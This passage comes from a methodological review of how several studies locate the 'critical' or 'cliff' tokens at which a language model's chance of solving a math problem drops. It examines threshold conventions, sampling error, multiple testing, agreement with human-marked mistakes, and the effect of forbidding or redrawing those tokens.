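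Bachmann and colleagues also found sharp drops within correct trajectories, though they measured them over pieces of a solution instead of single tokens. They call such a drop a tangent, because it often comes from an approach that looks promising but leads nowhere. On AIME 2024 problems, between 5% and 41% of correct trajectories contained a tangent, depending on the model. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-70B had the two highest shares, so the share did not simply depend on model size.

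When a trajectory has several cliffs, we need a rule for choosing the decisive one. When Ko and colleagues need a single token for an experiment, they take the first cliff in each trajectory, so that trajectories with many cliffs do not count more than others. This is sensible for the experiment, but the first cliff may not be the one that led to the wrong answer. For example, the ratio in a wrong trajectory might fall from 0.7 to 0.3, climb back to 0.7 and then fall to 0. The later cliff explains that failure better, because the ratio had fully recovered from the first.

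The best later rate of Subhnil and colleagues avoids this problem because it ignores any loss that the model goes on to recover. A researcher could choose the token at which this rate falls most. That would be the second cliff in the imagined trajectory and token 4 in the worked example, where the best later ratio falls from 0.594 to 0.234.

### How much the threshold matters

Ko and colleagues took the cliff rule's base threshold of 0.1 from Bachmann and colleagues, who had used it in their test for monotone curves. That test compares whole pieces of a solution, and a drop of 0.1 over a twentieth of a solution is not obviously comparable to a drop of 0.1 at one token. Ko and colleagues also considered 0.2 but rejected it as too strict, because it missed many tokens that they thought had clearly triggered a failure. Their reason for rejecting 0.2 therefore depends on their own judgment of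 which tokens the rule should find.

They did, however, publish the counts for four base thresholds, added up over seven models and 1,610 trajectories:

| Base threshold | Smallest drop that can qualify | Cliff tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.180 to 0.241 | 709 |
| 0.2 | 0.294 to 0.337 | 202 |
| 0.3 | 0.401 to 0.431 | 120 |
| 0.4 | 0.503 to 0.523 | 80 |

Raising the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 removes 72% of the cliff tokens. Most of the tokens that the published rule selects therefore lower the ratio only moderately, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The 80 tokens in the last row each lowered it by more than 0.5, and losses that large appear in at most 5% of trajectories in these data.

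The threshold also affects comparisons between models. At 0.1, Qwen3-0.6B has 124 cliff tokens and Llama-3.1-8B has 127, but at 0.2 they have 24 and 43. From the lowest threshold to the highest, Qwen3-4B drops from 72 cliff tokens to two, while Llama-3.1-8B drops from 127 to 22. A claim that one model has more cliff tokens than another is hard to interpret unless it includes the threshold, and preferably counts at several thresholds.

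In the worked example, token 4 remains a cliff at a base threshold of 0.2, because its drop of 0.375 exceeds the required 0.332. At a base threshold of 0.3, the required drop rises to 0.432, so the trajectory no longer contains a cliff, even though the model and its solution are the same.

All these thresholds are largely conventions. The success probability is continuous, and there is no mathematical reason to treat a drop of 0.19 differently from one of 0.18. The level rules have the same problem, because how easily a ratio reaches 0 depends on the number of rollouts, but it is less visible because 0 looks like a natural boundary. If the true success probability after a token is 0.01, 64 rollouts will all fail about half the time, while 529 will all fail less than 1% of the time. Running more rollouts therefore tends to move the critical token of Lin and colleagues later in the trajectory.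 Cliffs, by contrast, become easier to find with more rollouts, because a smaller standard error lowers the threshold a drop must meet.

A convention can still be useful if researchers share it, as the 5% level in statistical tests is, because they can then compare their results. But each group here chose its own thresholds, mostly for practical reasons, and often reports results for only one setting. A researcher could avoid thresholds by always choosing the largest drop, but this would select a token even in a trajectory where every drop is sampling error.

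### Looking for breaks in the whole curve

Bigelow and colleagues use change-point detection, which tests whether a model with abrupt breaks fits the whole curve better than a model without them. They do this instead of comparing neighbouring ratios one pair at a time.

They first reduce the distribution of answers at each position to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the solution. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between each answer's shares in the two distributions. If the worked example had only two possible answers, the distance would be 0.04 after token 3 and 0.57 after token 4.

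Bigelow and colleagues next fit a series of straight lines to the distances. Each line may be flat or slope gently, which allows for slow drift, and can start at a different height from where the previous one ended. The fit is Bayesian, so it assigns probabilities to the number and positions of breaks instead of returning one best answer. They conclude that a sequence has a change point if at least one break is more than nine times as probable as none. They call this ratio the Bayes factor and describe 9 as a typical threshold, comparable to the 5% significance level in other tests.

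The share of GPT-3.5 solutions with at least one change point was 63% when the model had to join the last letters of four names, 43% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), 27% on GSM8K and 0% on a simple coin-flip puzzle. This method therefore detects no sudden change in many solutions, which a rule that always returns a token would have hidden.

Comparing all the final answers also reveals changes that the correctness ratio can miss. In one GSM8K solution, an opening parenthesis was a change point. The most likely final answer was $3,528 after the parenthesis but $504 after the alternative token "by". Both are wrong, since the correct answer was 21, so the correctness ratio might have been nearly the same after either token.

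However, measuring the distance from the start can miss later changes. Suppose nearly all completions give answer A at first, then B, then C. B and C are equally far from A, so the curve stays flat when the answer switches from B to C. Bigelow and colleagues also tuned a noise setting by hand to reduce false positives in flat curves, and they chose their distance measure because its results best matched their own impression of where the changes were.

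The same paper also tests tokens the model could have written but did not. At each position, it compares the answers that follow the token in the solution with those that follow each probable alternative. If the distance between the two sets of answers exceeds a threshold, 0.6 in the main results, the alternative counts as a fork. With two possible answers, this means at least 42 percentage points move from one to the other. Bigelow and colleagues then estimate how likely the model is to complete the solution without sampling a fork.

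On the coin-flip puzzle this probability averaged only 0.20, although none of the solutions contained a change point. Across all tasks, the number of change points in a solution showed no correlation with this probability. A solution can look stable throughout and still contain many places where a different token would have led to a different answer.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) replaced the distance from the start with the answer counts themselves. Their method splits the trajectory into segments so that the counts within each segment fit together well, and it adds a penalty for each additional break. They chose the penalty value that gave the best predictions of held-out rollouts, rather than setting it by hand. This partly answers the objection about conventions, because the data determine how large a change must be to justify a break. The method can also detect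 a switch between B and C, which the distance from the start can miss.

Their experiments give some support to looking for sudden changes. When they drew 1,000 samples for each probable next token, the curve of answers became smooth except at a few points where it jumped. If this holds more widely, the jumps are a real feature of the text rather than a result of applying a threshold to a gradual change. The evidence so far comes from two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, and only two questions had as many as 1,000 samples.

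*Forking Fast* still needed a threshold to check how well its method works near the jumps. It defines a forking point as a position where more than a set share of the answers changes from one measurement to the next, and reports results for shares of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The method did clearly better than the raw data at 0.10 but no better at 0.15. At 0.20, where only 21 questions had a large enough jump, it did slightly worse.

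## How much of the measured curve is sampling noise?

If a model's success probability stayed at exactly 0.5 for 300 tokens, sampling noise alone would still make the ratios measured from 64 rollouts after each token range from about 0.32 to 0.68. Neighbouring ratios would differ by 0.07 on average, and the largest drop between neighbours would typically be around 0.25, which is large enough to count as a cliff.

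### The error of a single ratio

Rollouts from the same prefix are independent and each succeeds with probability V, so the number of successes in N rollouts follows a binomial distribution. The ratio of successes to rollouts has a standard error of √[V(1 − V) / N]. This is largest when V is 0.5, where 64 rollouts give a standard error of 0.0625, or four successes. The number of successes will then be between 24 and 40 about 97% of the time. A drop is the difference between two such ratios, so its standard error can reach 0.088, or between five and six successes.

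| Rollouts per prefix | Largest standard error of a ratio | Largest standard error of a drop | Highest true chance compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.250 | 31% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.177 | 17% |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.088 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 2.3% |
| 529 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.6% |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many rollouts. To measure a drop in probability near 0.5 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 770 rollouts on each side of the token.

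The last column is needed because the usual standard error formula doesn't work when every rollout fails. The formula uses the measured ratio in place of the unknown V, so a ratio of 0 gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies certainty. A better approach is to find the largest V that could plausibly produce no successes. If V were 4.6%, all 64 rollouts would fail 5% of the time, so 0 out of 64 is compatible with any V up to about 4.6%.

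Several zeros in a row are much stronger evidence than a single zero. Ko and colleagues stop their rollouts after 20 consecutive zeros, which amount to 1,280 failures. If the success probability was the same at all 20 positions, it was probably below 0.25%. Sampling error alone will therefore rarely trigger their stopping rule.

All of this assumes that rollouts behave like independent draws, which Bigelow and colleagues tested in *Forking Fast*. For two questions, they split 1,000 samples for each probable next token into separate groups and measured how much the answer shares differed between groups. With independent draws, this difference would shrink in proportion to the square root of the group size, giving a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −0.49, and the differences were 0.98 to 1.01 times those in simulated independent draws. They conclude that most of the jaggedness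 in a curve built from few samples is sampling error rather than the model reacting to every token. With 20 samples, they found it hard to tell by eye which sharp changes were real.

### Why the condition on later tokens is fragile

Under the rule of Lin and colleagues, a critical token must have a success ratio of 0, and all later ratios must stay below 5%. With 64 rollouts, a later position breaks the rule if four or more rollouts succeed. This rarely happens at any one position if the true chance of success is low, but the rule applies to every later position in the solution.

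| True chance at each position | No successes in 64 | Four or more successes in 64 | 100 positions all stay below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73% | 0.03% | 97% |
| 1% | 53% | 0.4% | 67% |
| 2% | 27% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 14% | 13% | almost never |

The true chance is well below 5% in every row, yet the rule's results differ greatly between rows. A stretch of 100 tokens usually passes when the chance is 1% and almost always fails when it is 2%, a difference too small to detect with 64 rollouts at one position.

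When the condition fails, the rule selects a later token. For example, if the success probability falls to 2% and stays there for 300 tokens before it reaches zero, about a quarter of these positions will show no successes, so there will be many candidates from the start. But about one position in 25 will show four or more successes, and each of these rules out every candidate before it. The rule will therefore select a token that is, on average, only about 20 tokens before the end of the stretch. Its position will depend on chance, and a second set of rollouts could easily give a different token.

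The looser version from Shi and colleagues, which limits later ratios to 10%, is much less sensitive to sampling noise. A position needs seven successes to break that limit. If the true chance of success were 2% at each of the 100 positions, all of them would stay under the limit about 97% of the time.

Lin and colleagues also assumed that the success rate after a critical token is zero for any number of attempts, because the definition requires a ratio of 0, but they did not draw new rollouts to check. If the true success rate were 1%, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of 64 new attempts would succeed, and at 2% the chance would be 73%. Their baseline for comparing keeping a critical token with replacing it is therefore probably somewhat too low.

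### Testing at every token

The cliff rule allows for sampling error, but only for each token separately. On a flat curve at 0.5, a cliff requires a loss of about 16 successes between neighbouring positions. The standard error is 5.7 successes, so a loss that large has a probability of about 0.3%. A solution of 300 tokens has about 300 such comparisons, so it would contain nearly one chance cliff on average. About 60% of such solutions would contain at least one.

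This is the multiple testing problem, familiar from medicine and genetics. Even a test that is rarely wrong will produce some false results if you apply it often enough. The cliff rule's 95% level limits the chance of error at a single token, not across a whole trajectory.

Chance cliffs should be concentrated in long solutions whose outcome stays uncertain. If the curve is flat at 0.1 or 0.9, the rule selects a token by chance less than once in 1,000 positions, because ratios vary less near 0 and 1. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this pattern. It had 96 cliffs in 33 trajectories, and its wrong trajectories contained nearly twice as many cliffs, on average, as those of any other model in *Cliff Tokens*. Long, difficult solutions also give a model more opportunities to make real mistakes, so the pattern alone does not show that the extra cliffs are due to chance.

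### Why the selected drop looks too large

Even when a selected token really did lower the success probability, the measured drop usually exaggerates the effect. Suppose a token lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.35, a true drop of 0.15. The cliff rule selects this token only if sampling error adds about 0.1 or more to the drop, which happens about one time in seven. In those cases, the measured drop averages about 0.29, nearly twice the true value. This bias, called the winner's curse, affects any quantity that researchers measure with the same data they used to select it.

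New rollouts remove this bias because they are independent of the rollouts used to select the token. Ko and colleagues drew new rollouts just before and just after the first cliff in each trajectory that had one. In the wrong trajectories of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of school word problems, 60% of the new rollouts that started before the cliff token succeeded, compared with 23% of those that started after it. A drop of 37 percentage points on new data is good evidence that many of these cliffs were real.

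Averaged across all models and problem sets, weighted by the number of trajectories, the new drops are lower, at about 0.23 in wrong trajectories and 0.11 in correct ones. Yet each token had shown a drop of at least 0.18 in the rollouts used to select it, and many must have shown more. In the correct trajectories, the original measurements therefore overestimated the drop by at least 0.07 on average.

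We would expect this difference between the two groups if some cliffs are real and others are due to chance. Real cliffs make a wrong answer more likely, so they should be more common in wrong trajectories, while chance cliffs have no effect on the answer and can appear in either group.

### Three types of cliff

Ko and colleagues sort cliff tokens by the model's uncertainty when it generated them. They check whether each token was the greedy token and how high the entropy was. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability.

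A deterministic cliff is a greedy token at a position where the entropy is below 0.0561. This is the lowest possible entropy when the greedy token has a probability of exactly 0.99, so every deterministic cliff token has a probability above 0.99. An uncertain cliff is a greedy token at a position with higher entropy, where other tokens also had a reasonable chance. A sampled-off cliff is a sampled token that was not the greedy one, at a position with higher entropy.

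| Model | Deterministic, % of cliffs | Uncertain, % of cliffs | Sampled-off, % of cliffs | Deterministic, % of all tokens | Sampled-off, % of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 34.4 | 17.7 | 69.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 | 73.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8 | 41.9 | 28.2 | 64.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 25.2 | 52.8 | 66.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 | 25.3 | 54.7 | 73.5 | 4.0 |
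| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0 | 28.8 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2 | 29.8 | 21.4 | 77.6 | 2.7 |

The shares for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B add up to less than 100% because three cliff tokens from each model fit none of the types.

Sampled-off tokens are 6 to 17 times as common among cliffs as among all tokens. Sampling error cannot produce this excess, because the error doesn't depend on how the model came to write a token. The limit on a true drop explains it, since the success probability can fall further at a low-probability token. These results suggest that the cliff rule finds many real drops.

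The share of deterministic cliffs rises with model size in both the Qwen3 and Llama families. Ko and colleagues take this to mean that the failures of larger models come less from unlucky sampling and more from choices the model makes with near certainty. They suggest that these cliffs may reflect biases shared by models in the same family.

### Can a token with 99% probability cause a cliff?

This interpretation conflicts with the upper limit on a true drop, which is 1 minus the token's probability. If a nearly certain token leads to a wrong answer, the ratio must already be low before the model writes it, and the drop occurred at whichever earlier token made it nearly certain.

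Deterministic cliffs had an average probability of 99.9% in the three models for which *Cliff Tokens* reports it. At that probability, the true drop would be at most about 0.001, and the study's top-p settings reduce it to exactly 0. Yet the measured drop at each of these tokens was at least 0.18.

Ko and colleagues do not raise this problem, which is an inference from their definitions, but it concerns a large part of their results. The shares they report correspond to 207 deterministic cliffs out of 709, or 29%. When they raised the probability behind the entropy limit from 0.99 to 0.999, 46.9% of the cliffs from Qwen3-8B were still deterministic, so borderline cases do not explain the result.

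The simplest explanation for cliffs at deterministic tokens is chance. Most tokens in a solution are deterministic, so most tokens the test selects by chance will be too. The share of deterministic tokens also gives a rough estimate of how many cliffs of all types are due to chance. In Qwen3-8B, 69.1% of all tokens are deterministic. If its 46 deterministic cliffs are all due to chance, and chance selects every type of token equally often, then about 67 of its 96 cliffs are due to chance. The same calculation gives about 13 of 111 for Llama-3.2-1B and about 294 of 709, or 41%, across the seven models.

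At a rate of 0.3%, trajectories would produce that many chance results if they spent an average of about 60 tokens near a success probability of 0.5, which would not be unusual. This estimate is crude because deterministic tokens may be more or less common where the outcome is uncertain, which would change how often they are selected by chance.

If the explanation is right, the trend with model size reflects a higher proportion of chance cliffs in larger models and would not be evidence about confident mistakes. The estimated share of chance cliffs rises from 12% to 33% across the Llama models and from 46% to 69% across the Qwen3 models.

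Ko and colleagues report two other results about deterministic cliffs, and both are compatible with chance. In the first, they gave each of two Qwen3 models the text that led up to the other's deterministic cliffs. The two models ranked the same token first at 44 of the large model's 46 cliffs and at all 37 of the small model's. But two related models will usually agree on any token that one of them considers almost certain, such as the second half of a long word. The agreement would be informative only if it were higher than at deterministic tokens that aren't cliffs.

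In the second, Ko and colleagues used DPO to train models to prefer other tokens at the cliffs. For Qwen3-0.6B, training on deterministic cliffs helped less than training on the same number of uncertain or sampled-off cliffs. We would expect this if the deterministic tokens had done no harm, or if they were harmful but the model was too certain of them for brief training to change its choice. Ko and colleagues give the second explanation. The result for Llama-3.2-1B does not fit either explanation well, because with equal amounts of training, the deterministic cliffs gave the best scores on two sets of school word problems.

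### Could the software have produced these drops?

A second possibility is that the software converted each prefix to text and back, so the rollouts started from different tokens than those in the trajectory. Some rare symbols take up several tokens, and cutting one in the middle leaves a fragment that is not valid text. The model might do worse from the altered prefix, in which case the measured drop would be real but caused by the conversion.

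*Cliff Tokens* reports running its evaluations on vLLM, a program for running language models that accepts either text or token numbers as input, but does not say which form it used for the prefixes. Sampling should never have drawn the six cliff tokens that fit none of the types, so their presence hints that something did not match. Such tokens make up at most about 0.1% of all tokens from Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B but more than 3% of their cliffs. Six cases are still few compared with 207.

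Small numerical differences are a third possible explanation, but seem the least likely. Ko and colleagues note that repeated greedy runs can give slightly different scores, because the software stores numbers to two or three significant digits and groups requests differently each time. Rounding can decide between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, but it is hard to see how it could affect a token with 99.9% probability, or why it would consistently make rollouts fail more often after a token than before it.

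Chance probably accounts for most deterministic cliffs. New rollouts would test this directly, because a cliff caused by chance would disappear, while a drop caused by altered tokens would return every time. Ko and colleagues have released their code and rollout data, so other researchers could repeat the measurement for just the 207 deterministic cliffs.

### Checks before naming a token

A researcher who wants to name a pivotal token should first measure its drop again with new rollouts. At 64 rollouts per token, the curve for a 300-token solution takes 19,200. Running another 400 before and 400 after one candidate token adds only 800 and reduces the standard error of the drop to 0.035 or less. The researcher should then report the new drop and omit the one used to select the token.

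Correcting for the number of tests also helps. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tokens. With 300 tokens and an overall rate of 5%, the factor of 1.645 in the cliff rule becomes 3.59, and a drop in the middle of the scale has to reach about 0.39 instead of 0.24. Judging by the counts *Cliff Tokens* gives for higher thresholds, between 120 and 202 of the 709 cliffs would still qualify if every trajectory had 300 tokens. The correction is strict and will miss many real drops. Someone who needs a large set of tokens for training may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of chance results among the selected tokens, and accept that some are wrong.

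The last check needs no further rollouts, because it compares the measured drop with its limit, which is 1 minus the token's probability. Sampling error can push a measured drop slightly over this limit. For example, a token with a probability of 0.7 and a measured drop of 0.35 may well have a true drop of 0.28, so it is worth measuring again. A drop of 0.2 at a token with a probability of 0.99 is far over the limit of 0.01, and the researcher can discard it without measuring again. If new rollouts repeatedly produce a drop like that, the set-up is at fault, and the researcher can check the list of tokens that the model actually received.

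## Do the chosen tokens match the mistakes that people mark?

The critical token is usually not the exact token that people mark as the error. Lin and colleagues compared the two in the 200 wrong trajectories they had used to try out their rule. The base version of Llama-3-8B, which has no instruction tuning, wrote 100 of them on GSM8K problems and 100 on MATH problems. In each trajectory, people marked an error token and assigned the mistake to one of four types. The critical token differed from the marked token in 65% of the GSM8K trajectories and 87% of the MATH trajectories.

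### The comparison by type of mistake

The four types of mistake are calculation errors, missing steps, semantic misunderstandings (such as taking an installment for the whole debt), and degeneration, which usually means that the text has collapsed into repetition or nonsense.

| Type of mistake | Trajectories | Critical token before the error | Same token | Critical token after the error | Share that differ |
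|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: calculation | 60 | 17 | 26 | 17 | 57% |
| GSM8K: missing step | 17 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 82% |
| GSM8K: misunderstanding | 22 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 73% |
| GSM8K: degeneration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| GSM8K: all | 100 | 33 | 35 | 32 | 65% |
| MATH: calculation | 54 | 30 | 11 | 13 | 80% |
| MATH: missing step | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| MATH: misunderstanding | 17 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 100% |
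| MATH: degeneration | 21 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 95% |
| MATH: all | 100 | 56 | 13 | 31 | 87% |

Calculation errors account for 37 of the 48 exact matches. This makes sense because an annotator can usually mark the wrong number itself. A missing step has no token of its own, so an annotator has to mark something nearby, perhaps the start of the step that came too soon. Degeneration can set in gradually, so it also has no clear place to mark.

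Two rows of the table differ from the published figures, which appear to be swapped. The January 2025 revision of the paper gives the GSM8K mismatch as 72.7% for missing steps and 82.3% for misunderstandings, and repeats both numbers in its text. But in the paper's position counts, the critical token came before or after the error in 14 of 17 trajectories with a missing step (82%) and in 16 of 22 with a misunderstanding (73%). The printed percentages are also impossible for groups of these sizes; for example, no whole number out of 17 gives 72.7%.

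The swap doesn't change the total of 65%, but it does affect the paper's remark that misunderstandings diverge more than missing steps. On GSM8K the order is reversed, and the groups are too small for the difference to mean much. In the abstract of the conference version, Lin and colleagues report "substantial divergence" from error tokens but give no percentages.

MATH has a higher mismatch for every type except degeneration, for which GSM8K has only one case, so the larger number of degenerate solutions in MATH explains little of the gap between the two sets. Length may explain more, because a longer solution has more places where the two tokens can differ. Lin and colleagues generated about 581,000 rollout tokens on average for each GSM8K trajectory and 7.6 million for each MATH trajectory. If the rollouts ended at about the same point as the original solutions, the trajectories were roughly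 135 and 490 tokens long.

### What kinds of words are critical tokens?

Lin and colleagues also sorted the critical tokens into five kinds. Function words are grammatical words such as "the" or "of", and content words carry the meaning.

| | Function words | Content words | Numbers | Operators | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18 | 22 | 32 | 13 | 15 |
| MATH | 23 | 16 | 25 | 31 | 5 |

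Numbers are the largest group of critical tokens on GSM8K, and operators, such as plus or equals signs, are the largest on MATH. Among the GSM8K trajectories with a missing step, 9 of the 17 critical tokens were numbers and 5 were function words. Among those with calculation errors, 19 of the 60 critical tokens were numbers, less than a third, although Lin and colleagues write that these tokens are predominantly numbers.

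These counts would be more informative alongside each kind's share of all tokens. Mathematical solutions contain many numbers and operators, so a rule that picked tokens at random would also pick many of them. The counts do show that any kind of token can be critical, including those that an annotator would rarely mark, such as commas or the word "of", which are seldom mistakes in themselves.

### How can the critical token come after the mistake?

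A critical token must have a correctness ratio of 0, and a mistake does not always bring the ratio that low. Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and notices the slip in 10% of its continuations. The ratio after "54" is then about 0.1, so that token is not critical. As the model uses the 54 in further steps, it becomes less likely to go back and check. The ratio may reach 0 thirty tokens later, at a harmless word such as "so", and the rule then picks that word instead of the "54" that the annotator marks.

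Sampling noise can add to the delay, because a few lucky rollouts at later positions move the critical token towards the end. Some of the 63 critical tokens that came after the error may therefore be there by chance, and a rule based on the size of the drop might have picked the mistake itself.

*Cliff Tokens* has an example in which the largest loss does coincide with the mistake. Llama-3.1-8B had to sum the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13 and answered 22 instead of 25. The cliff token is the 7 written in place of the 3. Before that token, the model could still recover, but after it most continuations gave a wrong answer.

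### How can it come before?

The critical token comes before the mistake that people mark when an earlier choice has already made that mistake nearly unavoidable. In the Mathilda example, "owed" comes before the false amount. The same applies to any wrong number the model was almost certain to write, because a nearly certain token can hardly lower the success probability.

The chosen token can be very close to the marked mistake. If a model writes an equals sign and then always gets the sum wrong, the ratio is already 0 after the equals sign, so the rule selects the sign, while the annotator marks the number one token later. On MATH, 17 of the 54 critical tokens in trajectories with calculation errors were operators, and 30 of the 54 came before the error. Some of these may be cases like this, but the paper does not report how far apart the tokens were.

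At other times the earlier choice concerns the method. Abdin and colleagues give cross-multiplication as an example. For example, to solve 3/(x + 1) = 2/(x − 1), a model can cross-multiply and get 3(x − 1) = 2(x + 1) in one line. It can also multiply both sides by x + 1 first, which gives 3 = 2(x + 1)/(x − 1), and then by x − 1. Both routes lead to x = 5, but the second has an extra line with a fraction in it, so the model has more chances to make a mistake. If it does make one, an annotator will mark that mistake, although the success probability had already fallen when the model chose the longer route.

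Another example comes from a physics question about a helium atom that strikes a crystal. After the word "Given", the token "the" (continued as "the vibrational frequency") raised the chance of a correct answer, while "that" (continued as "that the potential interactions") lowered it. Neither word is a claim that could be false, so an annotator would have no reason to mark either.

Such choices were useful to Abdin and colleagues because they wanted to steer Phi-4 towards the methods it handled best, whether or not the alternatives were valid. They don't report how many of their pivotal tokens are valid choices. If choosing a method that Phi-4 handles less well lowered the success probability from 0.7 to 0.4, the method's first token would be pivotal under Abdin and colleagues' rule but not critical under Lin and colleagues' rule.

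On MATH, the critical token came before the error in 56 trajectories and after it in 31. If both orders were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that critical tokens reflect underlying problems in a solution, possibly before the error becomes evident. On GSM8K, the split was almost even, at 33 to 32.

At least part of the difference may arise because MATH is harder for Llama-3-8B than GSM8K. The model answered 56.4% of GSM8K test questions correctly but only 16.8% of the questions in MATH500, a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH. Its chance of success on many MATH problems is probably low from the start. All 64 rollouts from the first token may then fail, and the rule could pick that token if later ratios also stay low, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Lin and colleagues do not report the ratios at the start of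 the trajectories, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

### A mistake that did not cost the answer

The Qwen3-4B AIME solution that recovered after "But wait" also contains a mistake that an annotator would probably mark, a value miscalculated as 443. Neither of the two cliff tokens is part of this number.

In this solution, the model stated a falsehood and still had a good chance of success later, while two of the largest drops in that chance occurred at other tokens. Ko and colleagues use the example to support their claim that cliff tokens need not be error tokens. It shows that the two can differ, but it is a single solution, and they do not report how often cliff tokens and marked errors differ across their 709 cliffs. The second drop, from 0.44 to 0.16, is less certain than the first. It is about 3.6 standard errors, which would be very rare by chance at any one token, but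 an AIME solution can run to thousands of tokens, so a chance drop of that size is more likely to appear somewhere in it.

"Wait" is not a dependable sign of recovery either. *Oops, Wait* (2026), a study of such words in reasoning models, found that "wait" and "alternatively" are often more frequent in trajectories that end in a wrong answer. It suggests that models use these words when trying to correct faulty reasoning. If so, the words indicate that a solution has a problem, and many of the attempted corrections must fail.

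### How strict is the test?

Exact matching treats a critical token one position from the error the same as one 200 positions away. In the Mathilda example, "owed" and "$125" would count as a mismatch, although both belong to the same misreading of the question. A fairer test would also report how often the two tokens fall within the same step, or within five or ten tokens of each other. The 65% and 87% would probably be lower on such a test, perhaps much lower for calculation errors.

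The critical token matches the marked error much more often than chance would predict. In a solution of 135 tokens, a token picked at random would match less than 1% of the time, while the critical token matched in 35% of GSM8K trajectories. For MATH, the figures are about 0.2% and 13%. The rollouts therefore carry information about where people see the mistake, though they usually miss the exact token.

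Annotators may also disagree. In the Mathilda solution, one might mark "owed" and another "125". A solution that takes a different route from the reference answer is even harder to mark, because the annotator first has to decide which of its steps are sound. The January 2025 revision does not report how many people marked the trajectories, what instructions they had, or how often they agreed.

The critical token is uncertain too, because a second set of rollouts may select a different one. Together, these two sources of disagreement limit how often annotators and rollouts can match:

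highest possible match rate = √(agreement between two annotators × agreement between two sets of rollouts)

This holds on average if the annotators work independently and each set of rollouts is new. Suppose two annotators chose the same token in 70% of trajectories, and two sets of rollouts gave the same critical token in 50%. The match rate could then be no higher than √(0.7 × 0.5), or 59%, even if annotations and rollouts measured the same thing. A match rate of 35% would be fairly good against that limit, but if both agreement rates were nearly perfect, it would mean that annotations and rollouts usually measure different things. Both agreement rates are unknown, so the percentages alone don't show whether mistakes and critical tokens really differ or the measurements are just imprecise.

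The individual examples are better evidence of a real difference, because even careful annotators would not mark a valid method as a mistake. They also matter for how people use the technique. In a summary for general readers, Lin and colleagues write that it can "find and fix mistakes", but a teacher who used it to show students where a solution went wrong would often point to a correct token. The mismatch matters less to someone who wants to know where this model became likely to reach the wrong answer, since that can happen at a correct token.

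## Does changing the chosen token rescue the answer?

Changing the token often rescues the answer. When researchers cut a wrong solution just before a pivotal token and let the model continue, at least some of the new completions usually succeed. Much of this recovery follows from how they chose the token, because selection rules tend to pick a token just before which the model could still succeed. An experiment therefore needs a comparison that could have shown that changing the token doesn't help.

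### Drawing the token again or forbidding it

A researcher can change a token in two ways. The first is to delete it and resample from the same prefix, which may produce the same token again and often will if that token had a high probability. The second is to forbid the token, so the model has to pick another.

Redrawing succeeds as often as rollouts from just before the token, so the expected result is already on the curve. The expected result of forbidding follows from the averaging equation for V_t, where p is the token's probability:

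success with the token forbidden = (ratio before − p × ratio after) / (1 − p)

Suppose that in the worked example the model gave token 4 a probability of 0.3 and token 8 a probability of 0.9. Then:

- token 4: (0.594 − 0.3 × 0.219) / 0.7 = 0.754
- token 8: (0.047 − 0.9 × 0) / 0.1 = 0.469

| | Token 4 | Token 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the token kept | 22% | 0% |
| Success with the token redrawn | 59% | 5% |
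| Success with the token forbidden | 75% | 47% |

Token 4 lowered the success probability eight times as much as token 8, yet forbidding them raises it by similar amounts (0.54 and 0.47). Redrawing a token gains back exactly the drop, while forbidding it gains the drop divided by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the gain is ten times the drop. Forbidding alone can therefore make a very probable token seem as harmful as one that lowered the success probability far more.

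### Forbidding the critical token

Lin and colleagues blocked the critical token in 100 wrong trajectories from GSM8K and 100 from MATH. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled completions is correct. On both sets, pass@1 reached about 30% and pass@64 exceeded 90%. They assumed that pass@k would be 0 for every k if the token were kept.

The high pass@64 is largely a result of the selection rule, which picks the first token that qualifies. If the ratio one token earlier had also been 0, the rule would have picked that token instead. So at least one of the 64 rollouts from just before the critical token must have succeeded, unless the critical token is the first in the solution.

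If one of 64 attempts succeeds, another 64 will probably include a success too. If the true success probability is 1/64, the chance of at least one success in 64 new attempts is 64%. Forbidding a critical token that has a probability of 0.5 doubles the success probability, which raises that chance to 87%. If the true probability is 3/64, the chance is 95% without forbidding anything.

The 30% at pass@1 is more informative, although it mainly reflects how probable the critical tokens were. In *Cliff Tokens*, redrawing critical tokens gave the correct answer 5% to 15% of the time on GSM1K and MATH500, depending on the model. If a token with probability p leaves no successes, forbidding it divides the success probability by 1 − p, so going from 10% to 30% requires a p of about two-thirds. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and problems, but it suggests that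 models often write critical tokens because they assign them high probability.

### Redrawing before and after a cliff

Ko and colleagues drew 64 new completions on each side of the first cliff. In wrong trajectories from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, these confirmed a large drop in pass@1, from 0.60 to 0.23. For Qwen3-4B on the same problem set, pass@1 fell only from 0.38 to 0.36, so the cliffs almost disappeared in the new data.

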